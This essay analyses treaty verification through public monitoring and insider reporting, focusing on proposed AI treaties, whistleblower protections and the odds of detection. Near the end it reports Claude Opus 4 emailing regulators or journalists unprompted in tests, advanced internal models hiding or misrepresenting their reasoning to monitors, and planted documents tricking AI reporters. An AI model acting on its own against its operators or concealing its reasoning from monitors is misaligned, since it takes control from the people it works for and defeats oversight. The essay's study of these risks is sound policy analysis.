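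No treaty body appears to have adopted a scheme for the public to collect evidence. The IAEA does use public sources, including satellite images, in its internal nuclear safeguards work. But member states worry that these sources may not be neutral, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* reports that both the IAEA and the test-ban organization have pushed back against outside analysts.

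Analysts working from commercial satellite pictures have produced the best results. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, published pictures of a site at Natanz in Iran and correctly identified it as a uranium enrichment plant. JASON considered this an important early success for public monitoring. But an Iranian opposition group had named the site that August, so the analysts already knew roughly where to look. In 2021 researchers in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. No treaty limited the silos, and a field of them is very hard to hide.

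### Why a balloon is easier to find than a bomb

DARPA's balloons were eight feet wide, bright red and visible from nearby roads. The searchers knew there were ten, and an official stood beside each one to confirm the find. Inspectors looking for hidden bombs don't know how many there are, if any, so they can't tell when to stop searching.

A rough calculation shows how much the balloons' visibility mattered. About 350,000 people knew of the contest and were willing to report a balloon, or roughly 0.11 per cent of the American population. Suppose that such people were spread evenly across the country, and that 5,000 people passed each balloon during the day:

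- people passing who would report it: 5,000 × 0.00114 = 5.7 on average
- chance of at least one report: 1 − (1 − 0.00114)^5,000, or more than 99 per cent

If only 50 people can enter a secret workshop, the same formula gives a 5 to 6 per cent chance. The chance is even lower if the workforce is hand-picked. Advertising the scheme to a million more people in other towns would not increase the number who can see inside.

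A crowd can still notice a secret site's effects on its surroundings, such as new roads or unusual traffic. Insiders may also reveal secrets by accident. In 2018 a map of routes recorded by the fitness app Strava showed where soldiers exercised at bases in Syria and Afghanistan. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found that American soldiers had been memorizing security details with online flashcards that anyone could read, some of which identified shelters holding nuclear weapons in Europe. These cases are the closest public data has come to Melman's idea, because the information came from people inside the bases. But the Pentagon restricted location-tracking devices in sensitive areas within months of the Strava story, and a government breaking a treaty would probably be stricter from the start.

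### Danger to the people who take part

NTI warned that anything resembling recruiting citizens as spies could endanger both the recruits and the recruiters. MIT's payment scheme would be particularly risky in a police state, because it has to record who invited whom. If the police seized that record after one arrest, they could use it to find everyone else in the chain.

Naroditskiy and colleagues proposed making recruiters check their friends' reports and pay a penalty for passing on a false one. If a check costs $10 and two-thirds of reports are false, the penalty must be at least $10 ÷ ⅔ = $15 to make checking worthwhile. If only 1 per cent are false, it must be at least $1,000, because a recruiter who doesn't check will nearly always get away with it. This might work for finding balloons, but an informant reporting secret weapons would first have to confide in a friend, who might be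 fined for a mistake.

The safest approach is to collect only what people already post for other reasons, but this gives up most of the evidence from inside guarded places. An inspectorate that asks for help could accept reports without a referral record and remove details that identify the sender before sharing anything.

### Al-Sayed's critique of transparency

Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at Princeton University, criticized the belief that transparency brings security in a 2022 article, *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*. The workshop report that she wrote the next year with Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian describes how public monitoring can feed suspicion:

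1. A government treats another country as a threat.
2. Analysts buy satellite pictures of that country and look for signs of secret work.
3. The press reports what they find, and politicians call for an investigation.
4. The investigation raises new questions, and the analysts buy more pictures.

At each step people take secrecy as a sign of guilt, although a weak country may be hiding its weakness, as the Soviet Union did in 1955. The Chinese silos fit this pattern. After analysts found a second silo field in July 2021, U.S. Strategic Command said publicly that people were discovering the threat it had been describing all along. Al-Sayed and her colleagues add that pressure for openness from a few powerful countries may reduce trust elsewhere, and that disclosure can encourage an arms race.

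Access to the evidence is also unequal. Companies that sell satellite pictures vet their customers, and governments are often the biggest buyers. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures provided through an American government programme. Cheaper pictures and training would help analysts in poorer countries, but would not stop a supplier's government from cutting off access again.

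The critique is strongest against the idea that more data alone will make countries safer. It doesn't show that secrecy would be safer. For example, the Soviet laser at Sary Shagan alarmed the Pentagon for years until visitors saw how weak it was. Public data seems most likely to calm a dispute when analysts examine both sides and the accused government has a chance to answer, and neither is common today.

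### Wartime reporting in Ukraine

Ukraine has made the largest use of citizens' phones for military reporting. In March 2022 its digital ministry launched eVorog, a chatbot that let people send the location, photographs and videos of Russian forces. Users signed in through Diia, the government's identity app, which made it harder for Russia to flood the system with false reports. Hundreds of thousands of people used eVorog. In October 2022 another app, ePPO, let people report a passing missile or drone by pointing their phone towards it and pressing a button.

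These apps show that very large numbers of people will report when they support the cause and the government wants to hear from them. They are much weaker evidence that people would report their own government. The evidence that Ukraine probably used mines in Izium, for example, came from outside investigators, not from a government app. Requiring informants to use an official identity also makes sense only if they trust the state.

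Even with that trust, reporting was dangerous. Russian soldiers searched phones at checkpoints in occupied areas. A civilian who sends an army a target's position may also count as taking a direct part in the fighting, and could lose legal protection from attack while doing so. A peacetime inspectorate could avoid that legal problem, but a suspicious government might search phones just as thoroughly.

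### AI-made images

The hoaxers of 2009 had to alter their balloon photographs by hand. Anyone can now ask an AI system for realistic pictures of a missile in a barn from several angles. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices before officials said there had been no explosion.

Two of MIT's three clues would be easy to defeat today. A language model can describe the same false location in many ways, and software can disguise an internet address. The unannounced banner would still work if it stayed secret. An inspectorate could likewise withhold a few details of what a real violation looks like, but it would have to leave them out of the advertisements that teach people to recognize one.

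Even a good filter lets through many false reports if it receives enough of them. Suppose an office receives MIT's 62 true and 124 false reports, keeps all the true ones and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones. About 6 false reports get through, so 91 per cent of what remains is true. If AI makes hoaxes ten times as common and the filter works just as well, 62 false reports get through and only half of what remains is true. Machine learning can help sort reports, but Al-Sayed and her colleagues point out that there are few good examples of treaty violations to train it on, and that an opponent could corrupt the data.

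Fabricated images also help a government caught in a violation, because it can dismiss a real photograph as computer-made. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". It hurts outside analysts most, because a picture may be their only evidence. Inspectors with a right of access can treat the same picture as a lead and visit the site to check.

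JASON's advice to find independent sources is still sound, but a dozen accounts posting a dozen different pictures may now belong to one person. Matching evidence from a photograph, a satellite image and a seismic reading is much harder to fake, as is a long interview with someone who worked at the site and can answer unannounced questions from inspectors. Some cameras now attach a digital signature to each picture, which can show when a device took it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature would make a genuine photograph more convincing to the inspectorate, but it could also lead the police to the camera's owner if it identified the camera.

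## Insider reporting in proposals for AI treaties, 2024 to 2026

Satellite photographs of an AI data centre won't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers who design AI treaties have therefore put much of their effort into devices that would reveal what chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed these devices and found that most needed years of further research, but judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. Informants have thus returned to treaty design because technical inspection leaves large gaps, which is much the same reason that Melman wanted them in 1958.

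Scher and Thiergart called for asylum guarantees and for reporting channels that would work even under intense state surveillance, but they did not explain how to build such a channel. Baker and colleagues worked out a design the following year.

### Private visits to a protected building

Baker and colleagues considered agreements on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They assumed that a government breaking such an agreement might watch its engineers on camera and tamper with their computers. Encryption protects a message in transit but does little for an engineer whose screen the government can see. The engineers would therefore talk to the inspectorate in person, in a building that the inspectorate physically controls, perhaps near the engineers' offices.

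An engineer who chose to enter that building would attract attention, so the treaty would require employers to send relevant staff there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a guard at the door could not tell which visitors had talked.

Bohn's interviews offered similar cover, but his plan let the government write the list of people to question. Baker and colleagues noted that a government could still leave out the people who knew most, or send impostors. They suggested that inspectors compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and test whether interviewees know what their jobs require. An impostor might also reveal the deception. These checks should work fairly well for engineers with public careers, but badly for people whom a government recruited as students and kept out of public view.

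The visits need not take much time. Suppose that 1,000 employees go four times a year for half an hour:

- 1,000 × 4 × 0.5 hours = 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year

At a company with 100,000 employees, about the size of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the same schedule would take 100 working years. Baker and colleagues therefore propose focusing on the most relevant staff and letting people under less surveillance use anonymous internet channels.

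### Checking what the employer has declared

Many employees would have nothing to report because they would not know that anything was wrong. Baker and colleagues' answer to this is the most original part of their scheme. The employer will already have told the inspectorate what its chips have been doing, and an engineer may notice that the declaration does not match the work. A simple version would go like this:

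1. The employer loads its declarations, such as training code and figures on how much computing each project used, onto a personal computer.
2. The inspectorate extracts a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the files. This confirms that the employer has made the same declarations elsewhere.
3. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
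4. In a private interview, the employee tells the inspectorate about any mismatch.

This partly solves the problem of compartmentalization. The machinist in the pump factory could not tell whether her ring was for a missile, but she could have seen that it was missing from the factory's declared orders. Similarly, an engineer who trained part of a model without knowing its purpose could notice that the declared code differs from the code that ran. The check works only if somebody outside the conspiracy has worked on the falsified part. Baker and colleagues concede that a government might divide the work so well, and choose such loyal staff, that everyone involved would lie.

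No company would willingly send its best engineers to a private meeting with inspectors where they could hand over a valuable model. Employees could therefore describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not pass on models, data or code outside a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides would also agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that an employer could learn from its staff if inspectors were trying to obtain trade secrets. But an employer who may ask engineers what the inspectors wanted to know can also ask what they answered, and a frightened engineer might tell the inspectors nothing to avoid having anything to hide from the employer afterwards.

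Baker and colleagues also listed who would know about each kind of violation. Researchers could spot a false declaration about a model. A secret data centre would involve builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip suppliers, and staff in finance and procurement, few of whom need to understand AI. To further encourage reporting, they suggested training, rewards and asylum, with payment only after the inspectorate had independently confirmed a report. They rated the approach as simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, because its success depends heavily on how many accomplices a government needs and how loyal they are.

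### The whistleblower article in MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop work on AI much more capable than people. The agreement would cap the size of training runs, monitor large groups of chips and restrict research.

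Article X of the draft protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member government credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It lists employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, and also protects their family members and close associates. Governments must prevent retaliation of every kind, from dismissal to imprisonment and the cancellation of visas. They must also offer asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and help with secure transit. Mistreating an informant violates the agreement, as it did in Szilard's story, and so does revealing an informant's identity without authorization.

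The draft also cancels any contract that would stop an employee from making a protected report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which a researcher inside a secret government project could not count on.

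Scher and colleagues left out a fixed reward. In their notes, they write that states could pay informants, but that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They add that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants from their own governments, and that refugee law may need an addition to cover people who report AI violations. The asylum clause has older models in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

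The article is weaker on what happens after somebody reports. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre in China, the Chinese member could block the inspection, and the American member could block one in Nevada. *Article X*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, which would help only if the council had more than two members.

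Another clause of the 2025 draft obliges the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The drafters meant to help each power check the other. But the clause would also send an American engineer's report about an American violation to the American government. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect identities, because the details of the report might reveal who wrote it, as under Portnoy's screening plan. The web version of the article omits this clause, and a real treaty should either omit it too or exempt informants' reports.

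If the council blocked an inspection, the other side could still act on credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. The draft allows sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. This gives reports more force than any UN court could, but an engineer might hesitate to write a letter that could end with missiles hitting a building where friends work. A convincing liar such as Curveball could also do more harm.

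The draft also provides for the United States and China to interview researchers. The researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This oversight would silence most informants, unless the two sides used something like Baker and colleagues' arrangement, in which supervisors cannot see or hear what matters. Another clause, which resembles Rotblat's register of scientists, lets the coalition monitor the jobs of people who used to do research that the agreement restricts.

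### Whistleblowers among 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher, this time writing alone, published a catalogue of 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on AI research. Among the eight that concern secret projects, he ranked whistleblowers first, ahead of spying, interviews and search warrants. The ranking reflects his informal judgement of costs and benefits.

He pointed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, as a model for rewards. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. That model would suit cases where a company broke a national law implementing the treaty, but it fits a government's own secret project poorly because nobody would collect a fine from which to pay the informant. Szilard's deposit, or a fund that all members pay into when they join, would solve this.

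Several other entries in the catalogue resemble proposals from around 1960. Scher wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, and to encourage people to report. Bohn, Deutsch and Szilard had all asked for much the same. Scher also suggests research into better lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results.

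Scher's last suggestion for secret projects is to run sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit researchers for forbidden work. These could also serve the same purpose as Bohn's dummy violations, but they would overstate people's willingness to report, since turning in a stranger is easier than turning in one's own government.

### The clauses of 1960 and 2025 compared

| | Clark–Sohn plan | Secured-building scheme | Draft agreement |
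|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Everyone, at once | None, though selected staff must attend | None |
| Who can report | Any person | Mainly relevant employees | Anyone with material information |
| Channel | UN Inspection Service | Private talks in the inspectorate's building | Confidential channels, anonymous if the informant wishes |
| Reward | For the General Assembly to decide | Possible, after confirmation | An option in the notes |
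| Asylum | Informant and family | Suggested | Informant and family, with travel documents |
| Retaliation | Nations may not penalize informants | Routine visits hide who has talked | Governments must prevent it, including by employers |
| Limits on content | None | No transfer of models, data or code | Good faith and credible information |

Asylum for the family and a ban on punishment remain almost unchanged from Clark and Sohn's proposal. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear safeguards, European law, refugee law and Cold War asylum programmes as precedents for their whistleblower article, but not Clark and Sohn, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. People who consider what a frightened engineer would need seem to arrive at similar lists.

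The newer texts are better at getting the informant to the inspectorate, which was the weakest point of the older plans. They also reach private employers, though the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention had already done that in the 1990s. But they lack the UN courts and troops with which Clark and Sohn meant to protect informants. The AI coalition would have to rely on pressure from other governments, and the government that arrested the informant might be one of the coalition's two most powerful members.

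None of these AI proposals requires all citizens, or even all AI researchers, to report. The nearest thing is a precedent Scher cites for his appeal to leaders. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all the agency's employees to report to him any activities outside its charter.

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different parts of an organization regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Signatories who knew of such research would have to lie to conceal it, though they would not be obliged to report it. He thinks the measure would be cheap but would fail against a highly competent adversary, which could pick five people who knew nothing or were willing to lie. Choosing the signatories at random would make that harder.

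Dropping the general duty to report loses little, since most citizens would never come across a secret training run. Some reluctant engineers might have welcomed a legal order as an excuse to speak, but the compulsory visits partly provide that excuse.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Baker also supervised *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), a study of what makes people report. Beri drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent one and a half to three hours on most of them, recording 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work.

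At least 26 of the 30 seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. At least ten also had a grudge. Money played a part in eight cases, but only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the study cannot show how well rewards work. Beri and Baker recommend rewards mainly because of other research and the SEC's record. They add that a reward must be smaller than the fine. Otherwise an informant and a wrongdoer could break the law together and split the profit, as they could have under Szilard's million-dollar reward.

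Of the 30 people in the study, 17 suffered retaliation and three more may have (57 to 67 per cent). Four received death threats. Half first raised the matter inside their own organization, although at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. In a secret state project, someone who first complained internally might not be able to complain again.

Beri and Baker acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. It includes only famous people whose reports succeeded. The restriction to famous people probably explains why just four sought anonymity, since someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes famous. About 73 per cent of the cases happened in the United States.

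These limits matter even more for a treaty than for an American whistleblower office. The study shows that most people who spoke had moral reasons, but not that most people with moral reasons speak. Suppose 1,000 people know of a violation, half of them are troubled by it, and 13 of the troubled and 2 of the others report it:

- share of informants with moral reasons: 13 ÷ 15 = 87 per cent
- share of troubled people who stayed silent: 487 ÷ 500 = 97 per cent

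The share of people who stay silent could be even higher in a closed state, but this could not be seen in the sample, because a list of notable whistleblowers leaves out anyone the police arrest before their letter arrives. Most of the people in the study could also turn to newspapers, lawyers and courts, and the typical punishment was harassment or losing a job. The retaliation figure therefore can't be used to predict what would happen to a Chinese engineer, or to an American one who disclosed a classified programme to foreigners.

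One of the study's practical warnings applies everywhere: tips can arrive faster than staff can sort them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. By one estimate, 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, or roughly 500 to 830 each. An inspectorate with so few staff could easily leave a true report about a secret data centre unread until the training run had finished.

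### What the law protects now

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, so many warnings about dangerous AI are not covered. A California law covers such warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed as of 17 November (Tiahrt, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

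The European Union's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, as Scher and colleagues note. China encourages citizens to report corruption to its own authorities, but Article 111 of its Criminal Law punishes anyone who gives state secrets to foreigners, with life imprisonment in especially serious cases. American espionage laws pose a similar risk to anyone with classified information.

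No government appears to have backed an international channel for reports about AI. The American government has preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

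## Whether a small AI workforce makes reporting easier

Melman expected a secret missile force to occupy 20,000 to 40,000 people for two years. A government that wanted to build a forbidden AI model might need only a few hundred researchers, and most of them would understand what they were making. An inspectorate could find and question a group that small. But fewer people could report the project to it on their own initiative, and the government could choose each of them carefully.

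### How many people there are

Estimates of the AI workforce range from under 150 people to tens of millions because they count different things. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous computing budget that a leading model requires. That is one manager's opinion of who could lead such work, and a project would also need many other people.

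The contributor lists that companies publish with their models are a better guide to the size of a whole team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the companies define "contributor" differently and OpenAI's list leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Lists for newer models are not much longer. OpenAI named 470 contributors to GPT-5 in 2025, and Chinese developers named 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2.

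Scher's range of thousands to tens of thousands covers everyone who might advance AI. The low end is perhaps 5,000 people and includes only technical staff at the leading companies. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Adding every software engineer and chip-company employee would make the total tens of millions, but hardly any of them could build an advanced model.

All the contributor lists omit people who might notice a secret project without working on the model, such as those who build and maintain data centres. Ten of the largest chip and chip-equipment companies together employ about 900,000 people, though perhaps only a few thousand are crucial to making advanced chips.

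### What a smaller number does to the odds

Melman's claim about a single defector rests on the chance of at least one report, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n people recognize the violation and each has a chance p of reporting it. Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for p gives the willingness that each group would need:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Group | People (n) | Chance each must have of reporting (p) |
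|---|---|---|
| Luan's upper limit | 150 | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2 contributors | 168 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 contributors | 287 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 contributors | 470 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 contributors | 529 | 0.6% |
| Gemini contributors | 1,254 | 0.2% |
| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Low end of "tens of thousands" | 10,000 | 0.03% |

In the largest group, three willing people in every 10,000 are enough. With 150 insiders, the same proportion gives only about a 4 per cent chance of a report. Grimes's highest estimate of the leak rate for past secrets, 245 a year for every million insiders, would give 150 people much the same chance over a year.

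A short project is less likely to be reported. Suppose that each of 150 insiders has a 2 per cent chance of reporting over a year, but the forbidden training run lasts three months. If people are equally likely to report at any time, each insider's chance of reporting during the run is about 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one report before the run ends is then 53 per cent, compared with 95 per cent over a full year.

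Comparing headcounts exaggerates the difference from Melman's factories, however. If only 500 of 10,000 missile workers understand what they are building, each of those 500 must have a 0.6 per cent chance of reporting. Each of the 287 contributors to a model like GPT-4 would need a 1 per cent chance, less than twice as high. Most people on an AI team know that they are training a large model, even if they don't know what their employer has told the inspectorate.

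### Interviewing and tracking a few thousand people

A smaller workforce takes less time to interview, but it also includes fewer people who might report unprompted. Half-hour interviews with inspectors four times a year would take about five person-years annually for 5,000 researchers, compared with 900 for 900,000 chip workers. Interviews may also make each person more likely to report, because they reach people who would never have written a letter and give them an innocent reason to meet inspectors. If 150 insiders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of volunteering a report, the chance of at least one report is 14 per cent. If interviews raised each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 95 per cent.

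A government trying to defeat monitoring devices inside AI chips would probably need experts in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps a handful of very good groups in this field, whose members know one another, and 100 to 200 researchers including graduate students. Another put the European total at 200 or more. Inspectors could plausibly speak to most of them. In a chip factory, changing a design normally requires several layers of approval and physical tests, so other staff would notice even a small sabotage of the monitoring.

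Tracking where researchers work is less promising. A project that recruited 150 people from a pool of 10,000 would take 1.5 per cent of them, and many more than that change jobs in an ordinary year. A treaty that halted AI research would make the problem worse at first, because thousands of people would have to find other work at once. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to countries outside the agreement, since even a few could greatly help a project there. It also proposes funded places in safer research for former AI developers. These would give inspectors a record of where many people had gone and make it more expensive for a secret project to hire them. But a government could leave its researchers in their old jobs, with permitted work by day as cover, much as Biopreparat gave Soviet microbiologists a respectable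 employer.

### How a government could choose and watch its team

A government that needs only 150 people can investigate each of them, reject anyone who has doubts, and have the police watch those it hires. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, well-vetted group under surveillance could defeat reporting and interviews. Careful selection also makes the insiders' decisions less independent, so the formula overstates the chance of a report.

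A small team also makes an informant easier to identify. If a report contains a detail that only ten people know, the police have ten suspects. An engineer who realizes this may keep quiet, so a lower n can also reduce p.

High pay also weakens the incentive to report. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A government would not have to match that to keep people content, but a reward like Szilard's $1 million would hardly tempt a researcher who could earn such sums, though it would mean much more to a guard or an electrician at the data centre.

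A small group might be less secure than this suggests, for two reasons. The first is that people sometimes do nothing because they expect somebody else to act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85 per cent of people who believed that only they could hear a stranger having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it. An engineer who knows that only 20 people could expose a project may likewise feel responsible for acting. But helping a stranger requires little sacrifice, and Bergemann and Aven found that people in close-knit groups are less likely to report a fellow member.

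The better reason is recruitment. If a government approaches 300 researchers and half of them turn it down, 150 people outside the project know that something is going on and may disapprove of it. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, at least one report would be almost certain. A careful government would therefore approach only people it already trusted, or hide the project's purpose until recruits had joined. Either precaution would slow the project down and leave it with fewer good researchers.

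Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. This would slow forbidden work far more than reporting could. But the people who carried on would be those least troubled by breaking the treaty, and so the least likely to report one another.

### Large training runs and research on a few chips

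A secret training run on thousands of chips needs a building, a large supply of electricity and people to look after both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records also leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions of the rest have no known owner. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would hold about one in every 2,000 of the world's advanced AI chips.

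If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret project would have to use chips that somebody had hidden before the agreement began. The people who bought, moved and installed those chips would be valuable informants, and few of them would be AI researchers.

These workers need a way to recognize a violation. An electrician can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, but if the treaty published a list of declared data centres, he or she could check whether the building was on it. Suppose a secret site has 50 researchers, who all know the truth, and 500 builders, guards and technicians. If 200 of the 500 check the list and find the site missing, 250 people know instead of 50. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them reports the site, each person's chance of reporting then has to be only 1.2 per cent, down from 5.8 per cent. A government could respond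 by disguising the site as a military computing centre, so the list would have to cover those as well, and armed forces would resist that.

Research on better training methods needs far less hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in mid-2025, and nobody has a reliable way to find every such cluster. A team of five could do the work in an ordinary office. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the five reports the others, each would need a 45 per cent chance of doing so. A researcher working alone would have no colleagues who could report the work.

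The secret becomes harder to keep when the team needs to test an idea in a large model. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so testing them takes many more chips and more people. Reporting is therefore more likely to catch the use of a new method than its invention. How long that will last depends on how quickly the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as it falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail, partly because smaller sites employ fewer people.

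Ordinary companies are more favourable to reporting than secret state projects or tiny teams. A company that mostly obeys the law but has one department breaking a treaty can't easily vet its staff for willingness to commit a crime. Its employees can also turn to courts and journalists, as many of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study did.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI systems could further reduce the number of human insiders. If they let a government build with 50 people what once took 287, each person's chance of reporting would have to rise from 1 to 5.8 per cent to keep the chance of at least one report at 95 per cent. With ten people, each person's chance would have to be 26 per cent.

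By late 2026, AI was doing much of the research at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents finished 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that they failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

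Both companies measured their own work, though Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor key figures such as these.

None of these figures measures how small a secret team could be. An AI that leads a quarter of the work has not replaced a quarter of the staff, and the companies have used much of the extra capacity to do more. OpenAI said in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, that its researchers were running more experiments and that people still set priorities and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system. A government breaking a treaty could instead use that capacity to employ fewer people, accepting slower progress in return for fewer witnesses.

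The trend is clearly towards AI projects needing fewer people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, presents automating its own research as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. People drafting a treaty that relies on researchers to report should therefore not assume that a project in 2030 will need as many researchers as GPT-4 did. Officials would still have to approve the project, and somebody would have to guard the building and replace broken equipment. These people may become the main human witnesses, though most would know less about the model than a researcher does now.

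### AI systems as informants

An AI that does prohibited research might also report it. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove this behaviour or never add it, but it would need people to do that, and they could report it themselves.

In tests Anthropic disclosed in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists without being asked when it found evidence of serious fraud at a fictional company. A treaty that relied on AI reporting would need much more predictable behaviour. Somebody could also plant false documents to make an AI accuse an innocent company, and one trick could fool thousands of copies at once.

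The formula gives little reassurance here. Training that stops one copy of a model from reporting stops every copy, so a thousand copies do not count as a thousand independent witnesses. A secret project could also run its models on computers with no outside connection, so they could report only to the project's own staff.

Inspectors might also have trouble believing what an AI told them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Human informants can lie too, but inspectors have long experience questioning people.

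Inspectors may learn more from the records that AI systems leave than from anything the systems report on their own. Scher points out that close monitoring of AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. An inspectorate could require declared companies to log their research agents' activity and have another AI search the logs for forbidden work. It would have to verify that the logs were complete and that nobody had tampered with the AI reading them. The logs would not reveal a project that the inspectorate knew nothing about, and small models that run on ordinary computers are much harder to find than people.

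### Whether AI employees would report

Many people in the industry are worried about what they are building, and some already talk to outsiders. On 24 November 2026, Mills described conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer thought the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

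Mills does not say how many of the sources worked at the two companies. Suppose 20 did, out of 10,000 employees, or 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 26 per cent with 150 insiders and 92 per cent with 1,254. So even at that rate, insiders would not reliably expose a small project. The article is also not a fair sample, since worried people have more reason than others to speak to a reporter.

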